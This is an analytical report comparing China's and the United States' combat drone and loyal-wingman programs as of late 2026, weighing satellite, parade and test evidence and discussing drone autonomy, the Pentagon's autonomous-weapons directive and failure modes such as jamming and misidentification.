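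A satellite image taken ten months earlier, on 25 December 2025, shows a different group of drones beside the Sichuan. Six CCA-type drones and one Wing Loong type are on the dockside at the Shanghai shipyard that built the ship. TWZ's *Chinese Loyal Wingman Drone Design Appear Set For Deck Trials* identifies the six from their tail fins as a naval version of the Type C, which unconfirmed reports describe as a ground-attack design. TWZ first wrote that at least one of them was on the ship's deck, then corrected the article when the satellite image showed them on the dock.

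TWZ thinks the six were more likely mock-ups than aircraft, partly because there were so many of them. China often uses mock-ups when bringing carriers and assault ships into service. If these were mock-ups, they are evidence that the navy was considering the Type C for its ships, but not that the drone could fly or take off from a ship.

### Retired fighters near Taiwan

China could quickly acquire many aeroplane-sized drones by converting old crewed jets. *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026) bases this argument on images of two airfields. A July 2022 image of Longtian, on the coast facing Taiwan, shows what appear to be J-6 fighters parked beside modern J-16s. The J-6 is a Chinese version of the Soviet MiG-19 that China mass-produced in the 1960s and has since withdrawn from frontline units. Air forces rarely mix such different aircraft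 at a forward base, because each type needs its own spare parts and mechanics.

Aita then looked for where the J-6s could have come from and found Baofeng, an inland airfield with a great many of them. They are parked where crews could tow them away immediately, which Aita takes as a sign that Baofeng supplies the coastal bases. On this theory, China could convert the jets to fly without pilots and use them for one-way attacks in a war over Taiwan. Defenders would have to fire missiles at them, and any that got through would crash into radars, missile batteries or runways.

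China is well able to convert old fighters into drones. In 1984 it flew a target drone made from an old MiG-15, and it later used J-6s as targets too. A drone based on the J-6 was on display at an air show in Changchun in September 2025, according to a Chinese news headline that Aita cites. According to another headline, from 2016, the claim that China had 3,000 converted J-6s was a rumour and the number was 300.

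It is much less certain that those facts point to a force of attack drones opposite Taiwan. The images of both airfields date from 2022, and satellite images cannot show whether a J-6 still has a seat and controls for a pilot. Baofeng also has an innocent explanation, since the local government describes it as an aviation exhibition hall and a storage site for retired military aircraft. Aita calls the idea "only one hypothesis", but other passages in the paper present it as a finding.

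Even if Aita is right, these jets would be large one-way attack drones. They could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan but would not show that China leads in reusable unmanned combat aircraft.

### The FH-97A and the 2026 Zhuhai show

The FH-97A is a good test of how well Chinese displays predict real aircraft, because outsiders can compare several years of exhibits with an aircraft that eventually flew. It is made by Feihong, a subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned space and weapons company. Newdick (2026) traces its history in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*.

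Feihong showed a mock-up of the original FH-97 at Zhuhai in 2021. It closely resembled the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American drone, with an air intake on top of the fuselage and two tilted tail fins. In November 2022 the company brought the FH-97A, which looked like a different aircraft. The intakes had moved to the sides, the nose had changed, and the whole design was now much closer to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia. Feihong presented the new layout as better suited to air combat, whereas the first had been more closely associated with ground attack. This, too, was a display model. (Aita dates the FH-97A's debut to 2024, but Newdick's article includes a photograph from the 2022 show.)

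The FH-97A that arrived at Zhuhai for the December 2026 show is a third version of the design. The full-size airframe abandons much of the Ghost Bat layout and may return to the 2021 one. It has two engines and looks larger than the Valkyrie. Photographs on the Chinese internet show the same design taking off from a runway, and Newdick accepts them as evidence of flight testing. The aircraft at the show carries air force insignia. If authentic, these could mean that the air force is evaluating it, though Newdick does not treat them as proof of an order.

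Feihong was serious about building a loyal wingman called the FH-97A, but the design has changed since the 2022 exhibit. As far as the public evidence shows, the aircraft was still years from ready in 2022. Newdick does not know why the design changed. Cost may have been a factor, and Feihong may still be developing the Ghost Bat version in parallel.

Aita had expected to see the FH-97A at the Beijing parade. When a drone with its intake on top appeared instead, Aita took it for a redesigned member of the same family that was entering mass production. Newdick mentions a similar-looking drone under a tarpaulin before the parade, but writes that nobody has established whether it was an FH-97. More than a year later, the only public evidence for the FH-97A is test flights and one aircraft at an arms show, far short of mass production.

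Other exhibits at the 2026 show, which runs from 7 to 13 December, are at very different stages. The CH-7 is a large flying wing from another part of CASC, mainly for reconnaissance but possibly also for strikes. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) reports that its maker promised "full-scale operational units" of the CH-7 and another drone, the CH-9. Other state media described the CH-7 at Zhuhai as a flyable prototype. *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow* (Trevithick, 2026) could not confirm that it was flyable rather than a mock-up, because the exhibit wears grey military paint and the CH-7s seen flying had yellow protective coatings. The program itself is certainly real, since China first showed the CH-7 as a scale model in 2018 and announced its first flight in December 2025.

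State television also filmed two stealthy drones without published names at the site. One had been in the 2025 parade, but the other was new, and the Chinese military expert Fu Qianshao could not work out what it was for. According to Liang, Fu thought it somewhat resembled a loyal wingman, but it had no visible internal weapons bay, and carrying missiles under its wings would spoil its stealth. It also had no visible camera windows for reconnaissance. Fu suggested it might be a practice target for other aircraft.

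The least developed of these aircraft is a light fighter that China has displayed as models. AVIC, the country's main aircraft manufacturer, proposes to build it in crewed and uncrewed versions. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) describes the fighter as a concept.

### How far each aircraft has got

The table grades each aircraft by the strongest evidence for it. It separately marks reports of firing or service that come only from China, because they are weaker evidence than sightings by satellites or independent observers.

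| Aircraft | Grade | Source of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | Seen flying; in service and has fired, by China's account | TWZ for flight, Global Times for the rest |
| GJ-21 | Seen flying; has landed on a ship, by China's account | TWZ for flight, Xinhua for the landing |
| FH-97A | Seen flying | Newdick |
| CH-7 | Seen flying | Trevithick |
| Two large flying wings at Malan | Probably flying | TWZ |
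| CCA 3 and CCA 4 | Probably real airframes; an aircraft very similar to one of them is active at Malan | TWZ for the airframes, TWZ for Malan |
| CCA 1 and CCA 2 | Displayed | Kadidal |
| Unnamed new drone at Zhuhai | Displayed, purpose unknown | Liang |
| Converted J-6 | Displayed; use as an attack drone is a hypothesis | Aita |
| AVIC light fighter | Model | Fan and Liang |

The aircraft in the parade may have been mock-ups, so the parade alone does not show that they work. This no longer matters for the GJ-11, because satellite images, official film and the deployment to Tibet all point to a working aircraft. Activity at Malan has reduced the doubt about the two unmanned fighters, but serious doubt remains about CCA 1 and CCA 2.

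Inside Unmanned Systems reports that new designs in Chinese parades are usually at least in military testing and that most eventually enter service. But it gives no count, and people tend to remember the designs that succeeded. The process can also be slow, as six years passed between the GJ-11's first parade and the film that revealed it was in service. If the newest drones took as long, they would arrive in 2031, though one aircraft is a poor basis for a forecast and China may well be moving faster now.

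At the time of the Pentagon's conclusion in April 2026, there was good public evidence that the GJ-11 was flying and close to service, that the GJ-21 was flying, and that large stealthy drones were active at Malan. The evidence for smaller aircraft comparable to America's CCAs was much thinner and came mainly from the parade and the drones on the Shanghai dockside. Photographs of the FH-97A in flight were not widely noticed until December. US intelligence may have had far better pictures, but the public case for a strong Chinese program rested on the large stealthy aircraft.

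### What the pictures cannot show

A photograph can show whether an aircraft exists and sometimes whether it flies, but most of what makes a combat drone useful is inside it. Zhang saw a window under the GJ-11's nose and inferred what sensors were behind it from what such windows typically contain. The window's appearance doesn't show how good those sensors are.

The GJ-11's shape and the intake on top of its fuselage should reduce the radar energy it reflects, but its coating matters too. Song told Global Times that the coating absorbs radar. Satam looked at the same footage and concluded that nobody could tell from it what the coating is made of.

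Footage of a GJ-11 flying in formation with a J-20 is weak evidence that the two can operate together, because it would look the same if the drone were following a preplanned route and the fighter pilot had flown up alongside. Operating together in combat requires a data link that keeps working under enemy jamming and software that can use the data it receives, neither of which the footage can show.

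Reliability is the hardest quality to judge. State television shows successful flights. Satellites pass over Malan at intervals, so their images can show that a drone keeps reappearing on the tarmac, but not how many flights it makes in a month, how often it needs repairs after flying, or how many others like it have crashed.

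## How far the American aircraft have come in tests

Much more is publicly known about the two Increment 1 designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, than about any Chinese drone, because the US Air Force and the manufacturers announce most of their test milestones. But an announcement can make a test sound harder than it was. A "first missile firing" might mean shooting down a manoeuvring aircraft or launching at a computer-simulated target.

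### First flights

The Air Force chose the two companies in April 2024 to build prototypes close to the production version. The YFQ-42A first flew about 16 months later, in August 2025. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force details first test flight of YFQ-42A*, the flight supplied data on whether the aircraft was safe to fly, whether its software could fly it, and whether the equipment for later missions would work with the rest of the aircraft.

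The YFQ-44A made its first flight, which was semi-autonomous, on 31 October 2025, 556 days after its development began (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). Test teams normally keep a first flight well inside an aircraft's limits, so neither flight is much evidence of how the aircraft would perform in combat. The flights do show that the United States had two working CCA prototypes within two months of the Beijing parade.

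### Carrying missiles, and a crash

Before an aircraft fires a missile, testers usually fly it with an inert one that stays attached, a step called captive carry. On 23 February 2026 the Air Force published the first photograph of a YFQ-44A carrying an inert AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, according to The Aviationist's *Here's Our First Look At The YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone* (2026).

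According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the early captive-carry flights measured how the aircraft handled with a missile attached. Later flights checked the data link between aircraft and missile, and whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment. Captive-carry flights cannot show whether the missile will separate cleanly from the aircraft or how its exhaust will affect the engine.

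Three days after the photograph appeared, Shield AI announced in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that its mission autonomy software had flown the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert. The flight mainly tested whether the software and the aircraft worked together.

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

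The company's president, David Alexander, gave a fuller explanation in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics has flown almost 700,000 sorties with its standard autopilot, but that autopilot is for long-endurance drones like the Reaper, which do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could make sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, and the company had flown with it only about 43 times.

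The new autopilot uses "non-linear inversion", which means it calculates the control movements that should produce a desired motion from a mathematical model of the aircraft. The calculation depends on the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. If the centre of gravity is further back than in the model, for instance, the same movement of the control surfaces will pitch the nose further than calculated. Just after take-off, the aircraft has very little height in which to recover. General Atomics has explained the type of error but not where the wrong figures came from.

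One crash in about 43 flights is too few flights to give a useful accident rate. If every flight carried the same risk, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly one crash in 1,700 flights to one in eight. The crash is not evidence that American combat AI is behind, because the fault was in the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* distinguishes the autopilot from the mission autonomy software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace supply.

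Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the program for the Air Force, said the response to the crash justified a policy of accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The argument is reasonable in this case, though a program manager could make it after almost any crash. The fault destroyed one prototype with nobody aboard, and engineers found it before the Air Force had ordered a production fleet.

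The April 2026 report appeared six days after the crash. The officials had probably reached their conclusion earlier, since press accounts tie it to the parade. But when it became public, the Air Force had stopped flying one of its two CCA designs and had not announced a missile firing from either.

### Handing the aircraft to ordinary crews

The YFQ-44A kept flying during the week of the crash. Airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the Air Force will use CCAs, flew it on several sorties from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they were not engineers or test pilots. The purpose was to refine the procedures for deploying CCAs and keeping them flying in a contested area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*. The Air Force wants the drone in large numbers, and an aircraft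 that needs its manufacturer's engineers beside it would be hard to operate from a small base in wartime.

The unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) includes a photograph of the aircraft during weapon loading there on 21 July. The exercise supported Agile Combat Employment, a doctrine in which small teams spread aircraft across many bases so that an enemy cannot destroy them all by striking a few large ones. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A flew alongside crewed fighters, though the Air Force did not say which.

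Neither exercise tested the distances that a war with China would involve. In May the House Armed Services Committee adopted language suggesting that future CCAs may need enough range to deploy themselves from the continental United States, partly because Chinese missiles threaten American bases in the western Pacific. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, answered that CCAs would have enough range to "hop" from base to base, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). He may be right, but he was describing a plan rather than a test result.

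The experimental unit has had some practice in the Pacific with a different aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. In June the Ghost Bat flew with F-35s and other American aircraft around the Mariana Islands, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026 by Boeing* (2026). This account, which comes from Boeing, is evidence that American crews are learning to work with a CCA far from home, but it doesn't show that either Increment 1 design is ready to go to the Pacific.

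### The first missile shot

The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in July. An official photograph in *Test phase* (Healy, 2026) shows the aircraft in flight on 10 July, and the Air Force announced the firing five days later.

Mark Shushnar, a vice president at Anduril, told Breaking Defense that the aircraft took off from Edwards and Anduril's software then received a track of the target, a continuously updated estimate of its position and movement. A distant operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired. Shushnar called this an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike against a simulated target".

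The target was digital, but Wilsbach said that the missile "was tracking the target". An AIM-120 normally flies the first part of its course using its own navigation and updates from the launching aircraft, then switches on a small radar in its nose to find the target. A simulated aircraft reflects no radar energy, so Wilsbach presumably meant that the missile steered towards the simulated track. The test could not show whether the missile would have found and hit a real aircraft.

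Reports also differ on what the YFQ-44A fired. Breaking Defense calls the missile a live munition, while Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson described it as inert. The missile most likely had a working rocket motor but no explosive warhead, which would be normal for a test.

Australia and Turkey have passed a harder version of this test, using real targets. In December 2025 the Australian air force used an MQ-28 to hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, and Turkey's Kizilelma drone has shot down an airborne target with a radar-guided missile. The US Air Force has plenty of target drones, so it probably chose a digital target because it was testing one step at a time. But a CCA that has only fired at simulated targets has not yet shown it can shoot anything down.

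### Flying with fighters, and with each other

*Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A had flown with F-35s by mid-September, but that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team. A week later, General Atomics' aircraft appeared in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) also describes the actual teaming trials as still to come. As with China's GJ-11, formation pictures cannot show that the aircraft were working together.

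The Air Force also planned to bring CCAs into Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes it as a new kind of opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* lists advancing the autonomy software among the exercise's goals. Both articles were written before the exercise, so they are good evidence of what the Air Force wanted to learn but not of how well the drones performed.

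A more demanding test came in early October, when the pilot of an F-22 stealth fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot gave it high-level instructions instead of steering it, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The F-22 will be the first crewed aircraft to direct CCAs in service, so the Air Force was testing the combination it intends to use. The test required a working link from the cockpit to the drone and software that could turn a brief order into flight maneuvers. It would be much harder for a pilot to do this while fighting, with an enemy jamming the link.

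On 26 October, Shield AI's software flew two YFQ-44As in formation and through coordinated air combat manoeuvres over the Nevada Test and Training Range. *FQ-44A Fury*, an article in the Greek aviation magazine Ptisi, gives the number of aircraft and the location (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). The aircraft practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

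This flight tested whether two drones can keep track of each other and divide up a manoeuvre, which a flight with one drone cannot test. This also matters for the program's economics, because a fighter pilot can use several CCAs only if they coordinate among themselves. Most of the details come from Shield AI, which is competing with Collins Aerospace to supply the software and benefits from a good result. Two aircraft are also a very small formation, and performing a tactic correctly is easier than making it work against an opponent who reacts.

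### The shot from an internal bay

The YFQ-44A's July shot was the first AIM-120 launch from an American CCA-type drone, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. In November, the YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the Navy's China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the target was again digital. General Atomics had said in July that it expected to fire from the bay before the end of the year, and it met that goal despite the crash.

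The YFQ-44A has no weapons bay and fired its missile from a rail under the wing. Launching from inside the aircraft is harder, because the doors have to open into fast-moving air and the missile has to fall clear before its motor can damage the aircraft. Carrying missiles inside makes an aircraft stealthier, because missiles under a wing reflect radar. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, thinks this stealth could be a large selling point and might decide whether the aircraft survives at the front of a battle. That depends on how stealthy the rest of the YFQ-42A is, which a missile test does not measure.

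By December, the Air Force had demonstrated most of the separate steps of a CCA mission. A fighter pilot had directed a drone, two drones had manoeuvred together, and each design had launched a missile. The most informative next test would combine these steps by having a pilot send several CCAs against real targets that manoeuvre and jam, but the Air Force has not announced one.

### What the auditors' work adds

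The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in June 2025 that major weapon programs were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. The CCA program went from prototype contracts to production orders in 26 months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a production order comes well before a unit is ready to use the aircraft in combat, but the program is still moving faster than most.

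The GAO has also warned for years about buying aircraft before testing them properly. Its best-known example is the F-35, which the Pentagon bought in large numbers during development and then had to modify at considerable cost. The Air Force took some of the same risk with CCAs by ordering both designs in June 2026, a month before the first missile shot and four months before an F-22 pilot directed one. Software faults, like the one behind the April crash, are relatively cheap to fix across a fleet, but too little range would be much more expensive to correct.

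The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress but does not audit programs, has treated the cost of CCAs, the number the Air Force needs and the limits on their autonomy as open questions for lawmakers. Flight tests help answer the question about autonomy but do little to settle the cost or the number needed. As of July, the Air Force had not disclosed the program's total cost.

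### Talon Blue, the Navy and the Marine Corps

Northrop Grumman has a third design, Talon Blue, which the Air Force calls the YFQ-48A. It had flown by early October 2026, according to *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026). The company hopes to win later CCA orders with it. In December 2025, nine firms received early design contracts for the next batch, Increment 2, whose aircraft could differ greatly from the first two in appearance and cost.

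The Navy is further behind. It has tested CCA software on the BQM-177A, a small jet that normally simulates anti-ship cruise missiles in training. Janes reports that Shield AI's software flew one in August 2025. In December the software flew two at once over a sea range in California, according to Shield AI (2026). These tests are a cheap way to try software at high speed, but they cannot show how a CCA would operate from a carrier.

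In October 2023, the Marine Corps began flying the XQ-58A Valkyrie, the drone that China's first FH-97 mock-up resembled. In January 2026, the Corps chose Northrop Grumman and Kratos, the Valkyrie's maker, to develop a CCA based on the Valkyrie.

### Why the US has no acknowledged answer to the GJ-11

The United States was flying large stealthy combat drones long before the GJ-11 appeared in a parade. In 2004 a Boeing X-45A, a tailless experimental jet, hit a ground target with an inert guided bomb. The Air Force and the Navy were then developing such drones in a joint program, but the Pentagon ended it in 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, which eventually became the B-21, while the Navy continued working on combat drones alone.

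The Navy's aircraft was Northrop Grumman's X-47B, a flying wing with a span of about 19 m, wider than outside estimates of the GJ-11's span. It first flew in 2011. In 2013 it took off by catapult from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush and later landed on the ship, and in 2015 it refuelled in the air. China announced the GJ-21's first take-off and landing at sea more than 13 years after the X-47B's. The X-47B had two weapons bays, but it was a demonstrator and the Navy never armed it.

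The Navy had planned to follow the X-47B with an operational drone, but officials and members of Congress disagreed for years about what it should do. Some wanted a stealthy aircraft that could attack defended targets, while others preferred a cheaper one, mainly for surveillance. In 2016 the Navy settled on a tanker, which became the MQ-25. Its carriers badly needed one because their fighters were spending a large share of their flights refuelling one another. The Navy retired the X-47B and abandoned the proposed strike drone.

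The United States therefore lacks an equivalent of the GJ-11 mostly because of what it chose to buy, not because it could not build one. The Air Force expects crewed bombers to reach the best-defended targets and wants CCAs cheap enough to lose, and a large stealthy drone does not fit neatly into either role. That choice may have been a mistake, because engineers and crews lose skills when a program ends, and an early demonstration is of little use in a war if no operational aircraft followed it. An official comparing what each country has in this class today could fairly say that the United States is behind.

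The United States may also have a classified combat drone. The Air Force acknowledged the RQ-170, a stealthy flying wing for reconnaissance, only after photographs of it had appeared. But officials with the right clearances would know about such a drone, and three of them described the American program as lagging, which makes it slightly less likely that one exists in significant numbers.

### The two countries side by side

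The table compares the public evidence as of the Beijing parade, the April 2026 report and early December 2026. The American rows cover the two Increment 1 designs and Talon Blue. The Chinese rows cover stealthy combat drones and loyal wingmen, but not aircraft mainly for reconnaissance.

Counting publicly known test milestones favours the United States, because it discloses its tests more readily than China does. The Air Force announces CCA tests quickly, partly to keep Congress interested, so a milestone it has not announced has probably not happened. Outsiders mostly glimpse Chinese tests in satellite images and leaked photographs, or learn of them when state media choose to publish. The GJ-11's first live-fire strike, for instance, became public in November 2026 but could have taken place much earlier.

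Even with that bias, China was ahead on two rows in April 2026. It had a large stealthy drone apparently in service, and it had shown that drone flying with crewed fighters ten months before pictures appeared of American CCAs doing the same. The United States has since caught up on the second row and moved ahead in publicly documented tests of smaller, cheaper aircraft, but it still has nothing in service.

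| Measure | Country | September 2025 | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs shown | US | YFQ-42A, YFQ-44A | Those two and Talon Blue | No change |
| | China | GJ-11, GJ-21, four new designs; FH-97 and FH-97A as mock-ups | No confirmed additions | Also a redesigned FH-97A and one unnamed drone |
| Flown | US | YFQ-42A | YFQ-42A (flights paused after crash), YFQ-44A | Both, and Talon Blue |
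| | China | GJ-11; others unknown | GJ-11, GJ-21; probably one of the new designs or a close relative | Also FH-97A |
| Flown with crewed fighters | US | None announced | None announced | Both Increment 1 designs; an F-22 pilot has directed a YFQ-44A |
| | China | Unknown | GJ-11, in official film | GJ-11; others unknown |
| Weapon fired | US | None | None; YFQ-44A had carried an inert missile | Both Increment 1 designs, at digital targets |
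| | China | Unknown | Unknown | GJ-11, at a training target, by China's account |
| Ordered | US | Prototypes only | Prototypes only | Both Increment 1 designs in production |
| | China | Unknown | GJ-11 presumably; number unknown | GJ-11 presumably; number unknown |
| In service | US | None | None | None; an experimental unit flies the YFQ-44A |
| | China | GJ-11 at an operational base, perhaps for trials | GJ-11, by China's account | GJ-11, by China's account; others unknown |

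## How much the drones can do without a human operator

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, concludes that no military has yet fielded a drone that does everything for itself, from planning its route to finding a target and choosing how to strike it. It judges that Russia has come closest, though it also describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The US Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to do most of this work and leave the decision to attack to a person. Outsiders know much less about what Chinese software can do.

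### One sortie, step by step

An F-22 pilot flying with two FQ-44A drones might want them to guard a stretch of airspace. The Air Force keeps the details of the drones' software secret, but the general methods are well known from robotics.

The pilot first assigns the drone a task, such as patrolling an area, and sets how long it can stay, how far it can go and how much fuel it must keep for the trip home. Every plan the software then makes has to stay within these limits. The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October gave it high-level instructions in roughly this way.

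The drones then look for other aircraft. Each drone has its own sensors and also receives data from the other drone, from the F-22 and perhaps from a radar aircraft far behind them. The software merges these data into one list of objects, with an estimate of where each object is and where it is heading. Engineers call this sensor fusion. A common method is to average the measurements and give more weight to the precise ones. If two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂², and the error of the combined estimate is:

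σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If two sensors have errors of 300 m and 400 m, combining their measurements reduces the error to 240 m. But the formula assumes that both sensors detected the same aircraft. If they detected two different ones, the average shows a single aircraft where there is none. Much of the difficulty of sensor fusion is working out which measurements come from the same object.

The software also estimates what each object is from the object's speed, radar reflection and any signals it transmits, and the result is always a probability.

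Next, the software plans a path. It searches for the route with the lowest cost, where the cost combines fuel, time and the danger of detection, and it repeats the search as the situation changes. It passes the course, speed and altitude it wants to the autopilot, which works out how to move the control surfaces. (The fault that destroyed a YFQ-42A in April was in the autopilot.)

The two drones also share what they have found and divide up the targets. They compare the possible ways to assign drones to targets and pick the best overall, because if each drone chased the nearest enemy, both might follow the same aircraft and leave another free. The number of possible assignments grows from two, with two drones and two targets, to more than 3.6 million with ten of each, but standard algorithms can find the best one without checking them all.

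One of the drones then sends the pilot a proposed attack, with the target's position and likely identity and the weapon the drone would use. The pilot approves the attack, refuses it or waits. In the YFQ-44A's missile test in July, a distant operator gave the order.

Once the pilot approves a target, the drone flies to a good firing position, checks that it is still tracking that target, and launches a missile. It sends the missile updates until the missile's own radar takes over, then returns to its patrol.

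The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator selects which targets to attack. Software can therefore carry out nearly all of this sortie without the drone counting as an autonomous weapon.

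### Where it breaks

The radio link is the most obvious weak point. If an enemy jams it just before the pilot approves the attack, the drone can go home, wait or attack without permission. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operator intended, the directive requires it to break off the attack or ask for further input. An enemy could therefore make a CCA harmless for a while without shooting it down. This gives every air force a reason to let its drones choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the expected military benefit of fully autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications fail.

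Misidentified targets are a harder problem, because even very accurate software can produce many false alarms. Suppose a program labels 99% of aircraft correctly, and 10 of the 1,000 aircraft over a busy stretch of sea are hostile. It would flag about 10 hostile aircraft and 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. Real systems can do better by checking transponder signals and civilian air routes, but an enemy can imitate an airliner, and damaged or badly maintained equipment can make a friendly aircraft look suspicious.

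Software based on machine learning can also fail in situations that its training did not include. Engineers train much of it in simulation, where the enemy does only what they thought of. They can retrain it on new data from the war, but Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the data or the training process can alter a model's behaviour in significant ways that are hard to interpret. Retraining that corrects one mistake may therefore cause another.

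The Pentagon's definition of failure covers jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations as well as coding errors, so a drone that an enemy tricks has failed even if its software ran as designed. But under the directive, reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets".

### The common interface and the software contest

The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, a policy it calls "software sold separately". The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned design, makes this possible by defining how the mission software and the rest of the aircraft exchange information. The mission software might command the aircraft to fly to a certain point at a certain speed, and the aircraft might report its position, fuel and remaining weapons. If every company uses the same messages, the Air Force can replace one company's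 software with another's without redesigning the aircraft.

There is good evidence that a common interface lets different companies' software fly the same drone, at least on the YFQ-44A. Shield AI's software flew the aircraft in February and again in the October formation flight, while Anduril's own software handled the missile shot in July. But a common interface does not make software perform equally well on every aircraft. The FQ-42A turns, accelerates and carries its missiles differently, so software tuned for the FQ-44A would need more testing before anyone could trust it on the FQ-42A.

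The Air Force can buy this software from six companies: Anduril, Shield AI, Collins Aerospace, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Atomics. In June 2026 the first three won six-month contracts to get their software as close as possible to the standard for initial operating capability, the point at which a unit can first use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose one in summer 2027. The first six months end in mid-December 2026, so the Air Force will probably narrow the field very soon.

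The losers can still compete for other work, such as a future command-and-control project, and the Air Force can order software licences from any company in the pool, so the 2027 choice should be easier to reverse than a choice of airframe. The winner will still gain a large advantage because its software will collect most of the flight data. Anduril is in an unusual position because it builds one of the two aircraft and is competing to supply the software for both.

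The interface solves the problem only inside the aircraft. A war with hundreds of drones would also need software to assign tasks across the whole force and keep the drones out of one another's way. CSIS calls this software the orchestration layer and considers American work on it badly fragmented, because each military service is building its own version and each drone maker supplies one that works only with its own products. This criticism mostly concerns forces that mix many kinds of small drones. Two CCAs flying with one F-22 can manage without such software.

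### What outsiders know about Chinese software

The most striking Chinese claim, made on state television, is that one soldier supervised a swarm of about 200 drones at once. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so they don't each need a separate pilot. If that worked in combat, it would save a lot of labour. CSIS counts three to six people behind each first-person-view drone on a typical strike in Ukraine, so 200 of those drones would need 600 to 1,200 people.

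But the number of drones per person is a poor measure of autonomy. Chinese companies fly light shows with more than 10,000 drones from one computer, and the drones only follow preprogrammed routes. State television chose which test to broadcast, and its report cannot show whether the 200 drones made any decisions of their own, whether the soldier understood what they were doing, or how the group would perform if jamming cut off a third of it.

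The figure is also not far above those from American experiments. In 2021, according to Raytheon, which built the software, one operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both demonstrations used small drones, so they offer little evidence of how well a jet-powered CCA can fight.

Feihong says its FH-97A combat drone can detect and engage targets on its own once a human operator has authorised the action, Newdick reports. Photographs from the test flights show only that the aircraft flies, so the claim about its software is supported only by the word of the company, which was exhibiting at an arms show.

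Feihong also doesn't specify whether "authorised" means that the operator picks the aircraft to attack, or approves a mission and leaves that choice to the drone. In the first case, the FH-97A does about what the Air Force expects of its own CCAs. In the second, it is much more autonomous, and the Pentagon would put it in a different legal category.

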